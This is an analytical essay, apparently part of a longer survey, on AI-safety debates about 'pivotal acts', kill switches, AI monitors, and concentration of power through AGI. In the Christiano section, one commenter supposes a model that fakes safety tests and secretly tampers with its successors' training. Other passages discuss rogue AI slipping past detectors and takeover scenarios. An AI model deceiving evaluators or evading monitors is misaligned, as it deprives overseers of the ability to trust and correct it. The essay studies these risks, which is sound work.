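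By September 2026, companies were building ways to stop their own AI systems in an emergency, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). At OpenAI, an AI monitors the reasoning of other AIs and alerts staff to dangerous behavior. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to do its work. Critch's objection doesn't apply to these measures because they don't interfere with anyone else's property, but they also don't stop a developer who doesn't install them. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would go further by making advanced chips run only with a valid license. The countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge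 chip had the mechanism.

### The AI immune system

In his second post, Critch separates the result a pivotal act is supposed to achieve from the way of achieving it. The result, a pivotal outcome, is a change in the world large enough to put humanity on a safer path. One institution can bring it about alone through a pivotal act, or many institutions can each bring about a part of it through what Critch calls a pivotal process.

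Critch's example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. One company could build all this and impose it on everyone. Alternatively, some companies could design the emitters, others could manufacture them, and states could install them in their own territories. Critch says the example would need many more details and improvements to be adequate, but asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would make the world safe.

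Critch thinks the distributed route is safer because the world would change piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier in some ways, despite the extra coordination, because no group would keep alarming the others by preparing to transform the world alone. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI could be both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to stop all the others, and he sees this as a reason not to put that much power in one place.

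Yudkowsky replied with questions meant to show that Critch's plan sounded milder than burning all GPUs mainly because Critch had left the details vague. He asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AGIs would have to rewrite the world's software so that even hardware flaws couldn't let an attacker in. He also asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. Would it send AI drones to kill the political leaders who objected, so as to spare civilians? If so, who would control the drones, and could anyone be sure that the dictatorship would stay friendly to its own citizens?

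Calling the proposal a "dictatorship" is unfair, because several states and companies would each control a part. But Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse is a good one. If one country with large data centers stays out, a rogue AI can run there. If the others force it to join, they are together doing much of what Critch didn't want a single laboratory to do. Spreading control over many owners makes it harder for any one of them to abuse the system, but it also lets one owner block it more easily when it is needed.

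Detection may be an even harder problem. A commenter who builds hardware and software systems thought Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about security. Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, had been known for eight years without anyone reporting its use outside research, and engineers can already make satellite computers extremely hard to hack. But he worried about the emitters because he suspected that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would still need an explosive warhead. The system would then be firing missiles at suspicious computers, some of them perhaps in China or Russia. He sketched a design in which people review every alarm before anything fires, but he wasn't convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any recognizable behavior.

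Another commenter laid out the choices:

- An imprecise detector that fires readily will shut down nearly everything.
- An imprecise detector that fires reluctantly will miss rogue AIs.
- A precise detector that never changes has to recognize kinds of AI that nobody had built when its designers finished it.
- A precise detector that receives regular updates gives a rogue AI another target, because it can attack the people and software that supply them.

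*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* observes that if defenders could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, they would be safe from unaligned AI and from an obedient superintelligence working for a rogue state or for a company trying to take over. Open-source AI would also no longer threaten human survival.

Several of Critch's readers wanted a real example instead of a placeholder. One wrote that any advantages a distributed process has in the abstract are irrelevant if no such process can make the world safe. He argued that destroying everyone's AI hardware would clearly prevent AGI until people could replace it, and he knew of no equally concrete proposal for many institutions. Critch says he isn't predicting success, only claiming that a distributed process is safer and more practical to aim for than a single act. It is plausible that a distributed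 process is safer, but he can't establish that it is more practical with an example whose success he asks readers to assume.

### Plans that people are afraid to discuss

Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to shunning pivotal acts and the people who favor them. Critch had written that a laboratory planning such an act would have to hire people who think like "villains", a term he took from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Bensinger feared that such language would make many possible strategies unmentionable. He guessed that people who think a pivotal act is necessary already keep quiet because they expect a hostile reaction. If one of them later ends up in charge of an AGI, that person may rush into a plan that nobody has criticized.

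Bensinger argued that someone who sees a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should promote pivotal processes but also help reduce the stigma around pivotal acts, so that humanity is better prepared if it does need one. He wanted researchers to work through scenarios, assign probabilities and compare fallback plans.

In his reply to Critch, he also described an act he prefers to melting GPUs. Like Yudkowsky's example, it relies on uploads, but here thousands of copies of the best thinkers would monitor the world's AGI projects and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would destroy far less property, though the projects would still be watched by people they hadn't chosen.

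Bensinger thinks "safer" is ambiguous, because making one project less dangerous can increase the overall risk. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked some tests. This reduced the chance that a bad test would hurt anyone, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful AGI project that has to consult many partners may be less likely to cause a disaster itself but more likely to be overtaken by a careless project that does. He already expects careful projects to be slower, so he doesn't want to add any step that alignment doesn't require. He also thinks that a plan with many actors is harder to check for flaws.

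One of Bensinger's opponents thought the stigma fell instead on gentler proposals. He said people on LessWrong dismiss them as unworkable or too optimistic. He put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%. Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same odds, and suggested that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's idea seriously.

Critch and Bensinger are partly talking about different things. Critch's strongest objections are to an AGI developer that intends to attack its rivals, and a researcher with no AGI can study such attacks without intending to carry one out. But many of the people in this debate know one another, and some go on to work at AI companies. Another commenter warned that widespread advocacy of pivotal acts would make decision-makers less willing to cooperate with the AI safety community. Decision-makers may not notice which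 advocates are only exploring the idea.

### Whether any single act has to be decisive

Two days after Critch's second post, Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, questioned the whole search for a decisive act. He argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) that aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger without any particular step being pivotal. Such AI can speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI would be, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs have already fixed the easy security holes and taken the easy profits, it will be harder for a new unaligned AI to gain computers and money quickly.

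The case for many institutions depends on AI becoming useful well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Christiano expects AI systems to improve gradually at research, including alignment research. He thinks that by the time they can double the overall pace of AI progress, they should also be able to speed up safety work greatly. Yudkowsky expects sharper jumps, which would leave less time for AI to help with safety.

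Christiano also thinks that many proposed pivotal acts take far more power than their purpose requires. A laboratory that could forcibly restrict the world's powerful computers could dictate almost anything else, so existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. Christiano thinks that getting governments to restrict computers by ordinary political means would be an unusual success, but still much more likely than the very low chance Yudkowsky gives human survival. He has little faith in coordination, however. In 2019 he thought humanity was about as likely as not to rise to such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19 made him less hopeful.

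In *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, written four years later, the LessWrong user lc compares both men's arguments with what has happened since and finds Christiano's predictions more accurate. Christiano had expected AI to take on impressive projects by learning many smaller tasks and combining those skills in large collaborations with people, which lc considers a good description of AI in 2026. lc also thinks the term "pivotal act" leads readers to overestimate how powerful an AI must be before it can help. lc argues that governments could prevent AI development for more than two years if they were serious, because so many people have to cooperate to produce an advanced model.

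Commenters disagreed about how much the first four years prove. One said that companies had made AI very good at programming and AI research, but that it was still poor at the conceptual work alignment needs. Another replied that published results in automating safety research were already stronger than those in automating other AI research. A third argued that danger needn't rise steadily even if ability does. Several generations of models might pass every safety test, and then a slightly more capable one might be able to fake the tests and secretly tamper with the training of its successors. Christiano's approach could still work in that case, but the earlier models would have to help researchers find a way to detect such a model before anyone built it.

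## The case that safety plans can themselves be dangerous concentrations of power

Early supporters of a pivotal act worried mainly about whether the first team could control its AGI. They hoped the team would be careful and decent, and would use its power only to end the danger. Critics inside the field have since argued that such a team would be dangerous even if it meant well and its AGI worked perfectly.

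MIRI's circle saw part of this problem early. Arbital's page on task AGI lists moral hazard as the design's obvious disadvantage, because the people who use the AI may be tempted to misuse it. Programmers of a sovereign AI face temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power over others, while users of a task AGI face it for as long as they use the system. MIRI came to favor task AGI over a sovereign because it thought people could build one in time, but that design also left a few people giving the AI its orders.

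### A movement that gathers power

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) extends the worry from one imagined team to the whole AI safety community. He calls the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. He doesn't accuse its members of selfishness, and he grants that getting anything done requires some power. But a group that wants influence over AI in order to save humanity will do much the same things as a group that wants influence for itself, so outsiders can't learn much from its stated motives.

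As evidence that the AI safety community seeks power, Ngo points out that its members raise a lot of money and seek influence in governments and companies. They also try to shape the values of AI systems, favor people who worry about AI risk when hiring and making grants, argue against releasing some research and model weights, and recruit students, some still in high school. Ngo thinks the community does more of this than most advocacy groups because its members tend to judge actions by their consequences, and power helps bring about almost any consequence. Many also believe that the rest of the world will act too late, so somebody needs a central plan.

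Ngo argues that society resists people who seem to be gathering power, whatever reasons they give, because people so often invent good reasons for gathering it afterward. He counts several attacks on the safety field as examples, including criticism of its billionaire donors and the rise of an accelerationist movement that defends open-source AI. As more people realize that control over AI is a form of power, he expects those who are extremely good at winning power struggles to join the conflict, making strategies that depend on beating them riskier.

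In the discussion under the post, Ngo applied this to MIRI. He said MIRI had been trying to accumulate a lot of power while claiming it would use that power the right way, for a pivotal act, and would not replace governments. He thinks this claim makes little difference to how others react, because it is very hard to prove that you are gathering power for good reasons.

Ngo recommends work that gives outsiders less to fear, such as informing the public or designing institutions that keep power spread out even after AGI arrives. He also warns people against believing it is their job to ensure a good outcome. Someone who believes this has to worry that other people will spoil the plan, and so tries to control them. When they resist, the plan looks more likely to fail and more control seems necessary. He would rather people make contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates.

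### Replies to Ngo

Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post, which at first didn't disclose this. One commenter compared him to a tobacco company employee advising people who worry about the health effects of smoking. The advice might be useful, but readers should know where it comes from. Another pointed out that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from gaining far more power than any company had ever held. Ngo added a disclosure and a note that AGI companies seek power too, which he thinks the public already takes into account. His job doesn't make his argument wrong, but the second commenter had a point, because limiting a powerful company takes some power and a movement that stopped seeking it would leave the company with more.

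Others doubted that the AI safety community is unusually power-seeking. One asked whether Ngo was sure that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society seeks less power. Ngo answered that he had said "most" advocacy groups and had named the traits that set AI safety apart. The comparison rests on impressions because neither side measured how much power these groups seek.

The evidence for a backlash is also open to dispute. Ngo believes that safety advocates' hostility to open-source AI helped turn some anonymous Twitter accounts into an organized political force. He mentions flags daring the authorities to come and take people's GPUs, and libertarians who sided with the accelerationists because both opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. One commenter replied that accelerationists want the fastest possible progress and would have clashed with anyone who proposed slowing it. Another suggested,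 as a joke, that society also defends itself against people who focus on legitimacy, since their persuasion campaigns draw public criticism. Advocates of every strategy face opposition, so opposition alone doesn't show that power-seeking caused it.

A later reviewer of Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* thinks he and many of his readers underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue in the United States once it mattered to voters. If the reviewer is right, a more cooperative approach would protect the field less than Ngo hoped.

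Joe Collman agreed that avoiding power-seeking would be better if other strategies worked, but he didn't expect them to. He thought the field would need something much closer to its own people in power. Ngo replied that people who are very pessimistic about AI overrate power-seeking strategies because of a bias that people easily fall into. Collman answered that his own biases push him the other way. He also wanted any gain in power to come with constraints on how its holders could use it later. He distrusted anyone who asks for power now and promises that the right people will control it until its proper use becomes clear. This condition is stricter than MIRI's in 2017, which asked for a trustworthy command but gave outsiders no means of stopping it.

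### A plan that was bad even if alignment was easy

Wei Dai had been arguing against MIRI's strategy since 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, from late 2025, he returned to MIRI's plan of around 2013, which was to build a Friendly AI that would transform the world. Dai argues that there were already five good reasons to reject the plan, even if alignment had turned out to be easy. He is answering a possible defense of the plan, that it was worth a try because nobody yet knew how hard alignment would be.

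One was that MIRI would have put untested philosophy into practice. An AI that decides what future to bring about needs some account of what makes a future good. Yudkowsky had worked out his own position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Dai thinks nobody should try to solve such problems on a deadline and then build the answer into an AI while most professional philosophers reject it. A commenter asked Dai what he would say to someone who considers academic philosophy too broken to defer to, while noting that such a person could still be wrong even if the philosophers are too.

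Dai also argues that a small team could easily miss hidden safety problems, or fail to explain them clearly enough for anyone to act on. It could therefore never have been justifiably confident enough to switch the AI on. A cautious team would have seen this and stopped, which would have made the plan pointless, and a team that went ahead anyway would have been reckless. He compares this to cryptography, where researchers publish security proofs and the whole field has reasons to look for mistakes. Even so, some widely used systems with such proofs were found to be insecure years later, because the proofs had made a false assumption about what an attacker could do. A small team that valued speed and secrecy would have had far fewer people checking a harder problem.

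The plan's defenders had an answer to this. More than a decade earlier, Carl Shulman, another researcher in the field, had argued that the point of a small team was that it could hold itself to high standards of proof and abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks MIRI showed this when it spent some years on confidential research, concluded that it wouldn't work and changed direction. This is some evidence that the people involved could stop, but they stopped because their ideas were failing. MIRI never had a design that looked ready, so nobody knows whether it would have held back from using one. Dai thinks the world was lucky that MIRI's ideas fell so far short, because if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

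Another of Dai's reasons is that, if the plan had gone well, a small group would at some point have been able to remake or destroy the world. A further reason is that most people would not have trusted MIRI or any similar group with that power if they had known about the plan. He cites the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories oppose building superintelligence without "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A team working quickly and in secret could not have obtained that consensus or public support.

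One commenter who had signed that statement would still want a team to go ahead with the plan, even with an act like burning all GPUs, if the team had a real solution, had checked it many times and had gone through a "sane and moral process" to decide how to govern it. Dai asked what this process would be and whether anyone had written it down. The commenter didn't describe one, but replied that bad governance, public distrust and extreme concentration of power were very serious concerns that shouldn't necessarily stop a team in real life. That may be true in an emergency, but the team itself would decide whether there was one.

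Dai's last reason is that the plan predictably drew others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, into the race and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention and money.

### Compared with what?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued the other side because nobody else had. He described his reply as about 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. He accepts that untested philosophy, hidden problems, concentrated power and lack of consent are very bad, but he thinks nobody who builds superintelligence can avoid them.

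Byrnes gives the example of an international project modeled on CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics. He grants that its procedures would be more ethical than those of a small private team, but he would expect the result to be no better than if MIRI had built the AI in 2010, and probably much worse. He thinks the project would still make up its own philosophy and overlook obscure dangers, and some of its key staff would almost certainly end up in a position to seize enormous power. It would probably also expose everyone to a terrible risk that most people didn't want, and if it waited for the whole world to agree, somebody else would build the AI first.

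Byrnes is fairly convincing that philosophy and hidden problems don't become easy just because more governments are involved, but he is less convincing about power. Either an international project or a small secret team could end in a power grab, but it would be harder in the international project. Member states can send inspectors, withhold money and publish what they find, and a plotter would have to deceive or win over many of them. With a small secret team, outsiders may not know that there is anything to object to.

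Byrnes also argues that Dai was answering the wrong claim. He understood MIRI's pitch to be that the plan was very bad but every other plan was worse. If so, Dai couldn't refute it by listing the plan's faults and needed to show that another plan was better.

As an alternative, Dai had proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more exceptionally intelligent people, while trying to delay AI until they were old enough to work on the problem. Byrnes replied that existing geniuses mostly don't work on AI safety and have done more to advance dangerous AI. More geniuses would speed up both safety research and dangerous research, so humanity would probably reach the same disaster sooner. Dai's proposal also depends on the delay, since the children would need about twenty years to grow up.

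The two men disagree most about whether anyone can hold AI back for that long. Byrnes thinks superintelligence will require good ideas but not much computing power, so people can delay it but somebody will eventually build it. Dai still wants to pause or slow the transition to gain time. The leading AI systems of 2026 run in huge data centers, which governments can find and regulate. As long as that remains true, a long delay is more feasible than Byrnes assumes. If he is right that there are methods that need much less computing power, delaying AI will get harder every year.

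### Did the plan start the race?

Dai's evidence that MIRI inspired its rivals is thin. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* supports the claim with an article about Shane Legg. According to the article, Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai gives no comparable evidence about OpenAI.

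Byrnes objects that this shows Yudkowsky had influence by talking about AI, not by planning to build one. Yudkowsky could have given talks and introduced people without trying to build anything, and MIRI could have worked on Friendly AI in silence. In 2000 Yudkowsky didn't yet believe that AI was dangerous, so the talk wasn't even a warning. Byrnes would be surprised if Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, had started the company because he expected MIRI to succeed and wanted to beat it. He guesses that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail, and points out that DeepMind took a very different technical approach.

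Byrnes accepts there is a good case that publicity about superintelligence brought AGI closer, though it also helped create the field of alignment. But Dai himself urged MIRI in 2004 to put more resources into highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI. Yudkowsky probably helped DeepMind get started, but nothing in the exchange shows that DeepMind or OpenAI was reacting to MIRI's plan.

There is much better evidence that people worried about AI sped it up themselves. In a later essay, *What just happened?*, Ngo traces how safety researchers helped build the leading companies' products. Several at OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers people prefer. They hoped this would be a step toward supervising much stronger AI. Others worked on WebGPT, which could look things up online, partly because they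 thought this would make models more honest. OpenAI then used the code and ideas from this work to build ChatGPT, which one researcher from the period described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start its first large language model.

Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, disputes how much it mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo answers with OpenAI's results from an earlier model, InstructGPT. People preferred the outputs of a version trained on human feedback to those of a version more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. This shows that the method made models more pleasant to use, but it doesn't show how much later a product like ChatGPT would have appeared without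 it.

Ngo argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they say they want can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that fails to hold them to account. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, but he thinks the alignment community has lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds. He includes himself in the criticism. He joined OpenAI largely for its money, prestige and closeness to power, and he downvoted another researcher's post questioning the field's silence about AGI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

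A commenter on one of Ngo's related essays suggested a less damning explanation. It may have been much easier to make AI more capable than to align it, and anyone who warned the world about AGI was bound to inspire some people to build it. If so, the researchers may not have had a better option. But this only partly excuses a team that wants to carry out a pivotal act. Its members would also be subject to the influence of money, prestige and loyalty to colleagues, and if their reasoning gradually bent to suit their employer, as Ngo says his did, the rest of the world would have no chance to correct them after the act.

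### From rescuer to threat

By 2025 writers on AI risk were describing the people who control an aligned AI as a danger too. In April of that year Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with two endings. In the bad ending, an unaligned AI kills nearly everyone. In the good ending, the leading American project slows down, brings in outside experts and aligns its superintelligence. But that superintelligence answers to a small committee of company leaders and government officials, which gives them power over everyone's future. Things go well mainly because the committee chooses to help most people instead of entrenching itself. A pivotal act would put the world in a similar position, with no guarantee that the people in charge would make the same choice.

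Davidson's report on AI-enabled coups, also from 2025, starts from what those people could do if they chose badly. Besides the loyal AI workforce and secret loyalties in his story of Dr. Reeves, he warns that a few people could keep exclusive access to the AI abilities most useful for seizing power, such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. A team preparing a pivotal act would need an AI that obeyed it and was better at these things than anyone else's, and MIRI also wanted its ideal project to work in secret. So a team could assemble most of what a coup requires without anyone on it wanting one, and its founders couldn't guarantee who would be giving the orders a year later.

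Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, has acknowledged this danger, saying on the podcast Clearer Thinking that anyone who could build and steer a superintelligence would become enormously powerful. He called this a separate concern from the existential risks, but questioned whether it makes sense to speak of controlling a superintelligence.

Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, argues that AI governance has to guard against both anarchy and concentrated power, as the US Constitution tries to do with checks and balances. He doesn't think an agency that can approve or veto AI systems would be enough. In his view, the checks on those who govern AI have to become more robust as AI becomes more important, and both political sides have to be able to trust them.

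Ngo also asked people in the field to think of themselves as on a team with the rest of humanity. The commenter Noosphere89 rejected that idea, writing that humanity's survival might depend on uncooperative measures such as restricting open-source AI or centralizing AI development, and that people concerned about AI should be prepared to win power struggles if necessary. On checks and balances, he added that future governments will have to share their citizens' values more than any institution ever has, because rulers with advanced AI would have strong incentives to get rid of everyone else. If he is right about both, the winners of such a struggle would need to be unusually good people or accept limits they couldn't remove later.

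## Does a pivotal act amount to seizing control of the world?

The opening of Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* originally said that the Friendly AI in MIRI's old plan was meant "to take over the world in service of reducing x-risks" (existential risks). He has since softened the wording. Oliver Habryka objected that this wasn't the MIRI he knew. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI research fellow, thought the original description was closer to the truth than Habryka allowed. They disagreed partly about MIRI's history and partly about what counts as taking over the world.

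### What MIRI intended

Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years. As he remembers it, they were trying to make technical progress on alignment, build a large public field that could help, and get the people who would make the big decisions about AGI to think more clearly. He acknowledged that they might have had another plan before he knew them, or during the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential.

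Taylor asked how task AGI and pivotal acts fit into this. At the very least, she wrote, MIRI was advising others to think seriously about "using aligned AI to take over the world", because it believed the world was otherwise doomed. She remembered conversations at MIRI about melting all GPUs. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, the answer was that it had to be much bigger to "fix the game board". Her colleagues also expected the first AGI to be so far ahead that its makers could limit it in ways that made it much less efficient and still beat everyone else. Taylor pointed out that a lead this large naturally brings a massive concentration of power.

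Habryka replied that nothing on Arbital's list of pivotal acts sounded much like taking over the world. He sees an enormous ethical difference between trying to take over the world and advising people who are going to build extremely powerful AI anyway. He advises those people to have as much legitimacy as possible and to use the AI to upload researchers or prevent hostile superintelligences. He thinks this plan would be terribly reckless at present, and wants a leading laboratory to try it only if an intense race forces it to pursue AGI.

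Taylor then said she hadn't claimed MIRI wanted to carry out the act itself. MIRI's secrecy made it hard to know how much leverage the institute thought it had. Habryka couldn't rule out that MIRI had planned to build such a system, but he objected to people treating this as common knowledge.

Dai had been thinking of an earlier period, when the institute still talked about building a sovereign AI, and there is good evidence for that period. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky said the institute's mission was to build a Friendly AI, explaining, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Dai still changed the wording of his post to a "world-altering" Friendly AI, and added a footnote that gives the old phrase and credits the discussion with Habryka and Taylor. He still thinks Taylor is right that MIRI kept a modified plan, with a more limited AI, for quite a while afterward. He guesses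 that people at MIRI had different intentions and that Yudkowsky was the most eager to help build a world-altering AI himself.

The new wording is more careful, but it doesn't settle whether a pivotal act amounts to seizing control of the world. A sovereign AI that reshaped the future on its own judgment would have controlled the world in any ordinary sense, even if nobody at MIRI was giving it orders. Habryka's distinction between doing something and advising others to do it matters for judging MIRI, but it would matter much less to people living through a pivotal act, who would want to know how it would affect them.

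### Five meanings of control

People who argue about whether a pivotal act is a takeover often have different things in mind:

- **Coercion:** whether the act forces people to do or give up something without their consent.
- **Breadth:** how much of people's lives it governs. Traffic police can stop every driver in a country, but they have no say over what anyone reads or whom they marry.
- **Duration:** how long it lasts.
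- **Reversibility:** whether people could undo it if they came to regret it. An occupying army may stay for forty years and then go home, while a library that burns down in one night is gone.
- **Capacity to rule:** whether the people who carry out the act could govern everyone else, even if they never do.

It is hard to judge whether a pivotal act needs consent. In the comments on Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, one person compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people more willing to ban gain-of-function research. Another thought a better comparison was a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. They would release it without hesitation, because getting governments to approve it would take at least a decade, while people kept dying of viruses.

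Both viruses change people's bodies without their consent, and neither involves violence. The first changes people's political opinions so that they vote the way its makers want, which is a way of ruling them. The second leaves people as free to run their own affairs as they were before. So manipulation can amount to seizing control even without violence, but acting without people's consent is not enough on its own.

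### Why one strike is not enough

Dai doesn't think burning all GPUs would work. He writes that everyone would start building new ones the next day and the race would resume. He suspects that the act Yudkowsky really has in mind, which Yudkowsky hasn't made public, has similar problems.

A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argued that after the act, every government would regard the team as an enemy and would destroy it unless it could defend itself. Countries would then rebuild their chip factories and carry on as before, in a more hostile mood, unless the team's AI could defeat all of their armed forces. To keep society from collapsing, the team would probably also have to become the government, or take over or win over the existing ones. The commenter thought an AI able to do all this safely would be little easier to build than a full Friendly AI. A limited act was supposed to be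 possible before anyone had solved alignment completely, so this would defeat its purpose.

Using a task AGI raises a related problem. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a task as something the AI can finish with limited effort, within a limited region of space and time. Melting the chips that exist today might qualify, but stopping people from ever making more doesn't, because the job covers the whole planet and never ends. The operators could break it into monthly tasks, but then somebody would have to give the order every month, and the AI would have to stay strong enough to carry it out. In a discussion under that page, Paul Christiano objected that an AI that needs people to make every medium- and long-term decision would quickly become impractical. Enforcing a permanent worldwide ban would require many such decisions.

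Someone replying to the commenter on Critch's post agreed that melting the GPUs wouldn't be pivotal unless something also prevented new ones from being made. But they said the team might not need to defeat any armies. It could use propaganda written by an AGI, which needn't anger governments, or release tiny machines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to get rid of, and do almost nothing else. They gave these examples only as a reminder that there are many kinds of pivotal act, and didn't claim that either was a good plan.

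The first commenter answered that propaganda on that scale would also make the team a world government. That is fair if the propaganda works by deceiving or manipulating people. If it works by giving people true information and good arguments, they are still governing themselves, although it would be hard for them to tell whether they were being manipulated when the propaganda's author is much cleverer than they are. The commenter also expected people to get around the machines by building chips that the machines don't recognize as GPUs. The team would then have to keep updating its definition of a forbidden chip, and by doing so would decide what kinds of computer the rest of the world may own.

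Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory goes further in *We should think about the pivotal act again*, arguing that people would rise up against a ban on making GPUs if nobody told them the reason for it, so an AI would have to suppress humanity forever. An AI that could do this wouldn't need to target GPUs, because it could stop people from building a rival in many other ways. He thinks the traditional pivotal act is essentially social rather than technical, and that its supporters have left the suppression unstated.

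"Forever" is too strong. The team could explain its reasons, and people accept some bans on dangerous technology, such as the ban on chemical weapons, without permanent revolt. The ban could also end once somebody knew how to build AGI safely. But Barten is right that preventing new chips means controlling people. Even with wide public support, somebody would have to search for hidden factories, decide which chips are legal and overpower anyone who refused to stop. Governments do this, and a team that did it worldwide would be acting as a government, even if it enforced only a single law.

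The means of enforcing a ban on chip factories could also be used to enforce other rules. To find every secret chip factory, the team would have to watch mines, power stations and shipping in every country, and the same surveillance would reveal troop movements and political meetings. A team that could make a nuclear power close its chip factories could probably also make it change its tax system.

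Some people doubt that a private team could get this far. Another of Critch's readers argued that such acts are limited more by resources and time than by intelligence, because an AI's supporters still have to build the supply chains, factories and machines it designs. The nearest state would also seize the AGI as soon as the team revealed it. If the team tried to threaten countries into shutting down their projects, it could expect a police search or, depending on its location, a missile strike. These obstacles would be smaller for a team that already worked for a powerful government. This makes a state more likely to carry out the act, and people in other countries would have had no say in choosing that state's leaders.

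### The case that it need not be a takeover

The definition of a pivotal act doesn't require anyone to rule anyone else. Some acts on Arbital's list, such as making volunteers more intelligent, don't obviously coerce anyone. The list treats a world government as only a borderline case, so its author doesn't seem to have thought that the main examples required one. But the list doesn't explain how an AGI would prevent hostile superintelligences everywhere, even temporarily, without monitoring the whole world much as such a government would.

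The team could also limit its AI. A task AGI needs only as much power as its task requires, at least if its builders can solve the safety problems this involves. One design on Arbital is an oracle, which only answers questions. Another is a "behaviorist genie", which may understand matter well enough to invent molecular machines but is not allowed to model human minds in any detail. It would therefore be bad at writing propaganda or advising the operators on how to win over generals. But it could still design weapons, so this limit would hinder the operators much more in taking power by persuasion than in taking it by force.

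Another safeguard is to divide control of the AI. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* discusses the danger that a project's directors will declare themselves "God-Emperors". Adding overseers may only move the temptation to people who are even less trustworthy. A better arrangement would require both the programmers and the overseers to agree before the AI carries out any task. But if the overseers could take the technology and rebuild it within a month to obey only them, the programmers' veto would protect people for only that month. Requiring both groups to agree also doesn't protect outsiders if the two groups want the same thing.

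Finally, the people in charge could give up their power. The plan MIRI described in 2017 left the major decisions about the future to humanity, after a stable period for reflection. But if the team dismantled its enforcement system before anyone knew how to build AGI safely, the original danger would return. The team would therefore have to keep its power until it judged for itself that giving it up was safe. If its members changed their minds, nobody else would be strong enough to remove them. An honest promise to hand over power has some value, but it is a much weaker safeguard than an election the team could lose.

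### What the first people with an AGI would do

Seth Herd originally expected the first people with an AGI not to attempt a pivotal act. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he assumed that AI would improve fairly gradually, so the first AGI couldn't simply invent tiny robots to melt everyone's chips. It would have to break into rival projects' computers, sabotage them, and then monitor the world closely to prevent new projects. This might fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might lack the nerve to try it. Governments would be more likely to try, but also more likely to set off a nuclear war.

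After discussing the post with readers, Herd changed his mind. He now thinks the danger of letting AGI spread is so obvious that the first group or groups to control one will probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before AGIs that can fully improve themselves become common. This is a guess about how a few people would behave in an unprecedented situation, but it is plausible because they would fear what others might do with the same technology and would have a superhuman adviser explaining the danger to them.

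One reader had pointed out a contradiction in the original version. Herd had written that whoever attacked first would probably win, but also that a pivotal act would be difficult. The reader argued that an attacker can't win for long without preventing others from building a new AI, and that an attack that did this would itself be the pivotal act. Herd agreed that both take the same capabilities, but answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. He added that decent people might put it off until it had become even bloodier and, worse, that the most ruthless person might be the one to carry it out. On this view, a pivotal act and a conquest could begin the same way, and the people affected could tell them apart only by what the winners did afterward.

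Herd suggests some ways to spread this power. If only a few groups had AGI and their values were similar, they could act together. A loose coalition of AGIs and their directors could also monitor the whole world, perhaps with encryption that protected people's privacy, though he doesn't know whether that is possible. The coalition would coerce countries outside it just as much as a single team would. But each member would have some power to resist the others, so none could easily turn the system to its own purposes.

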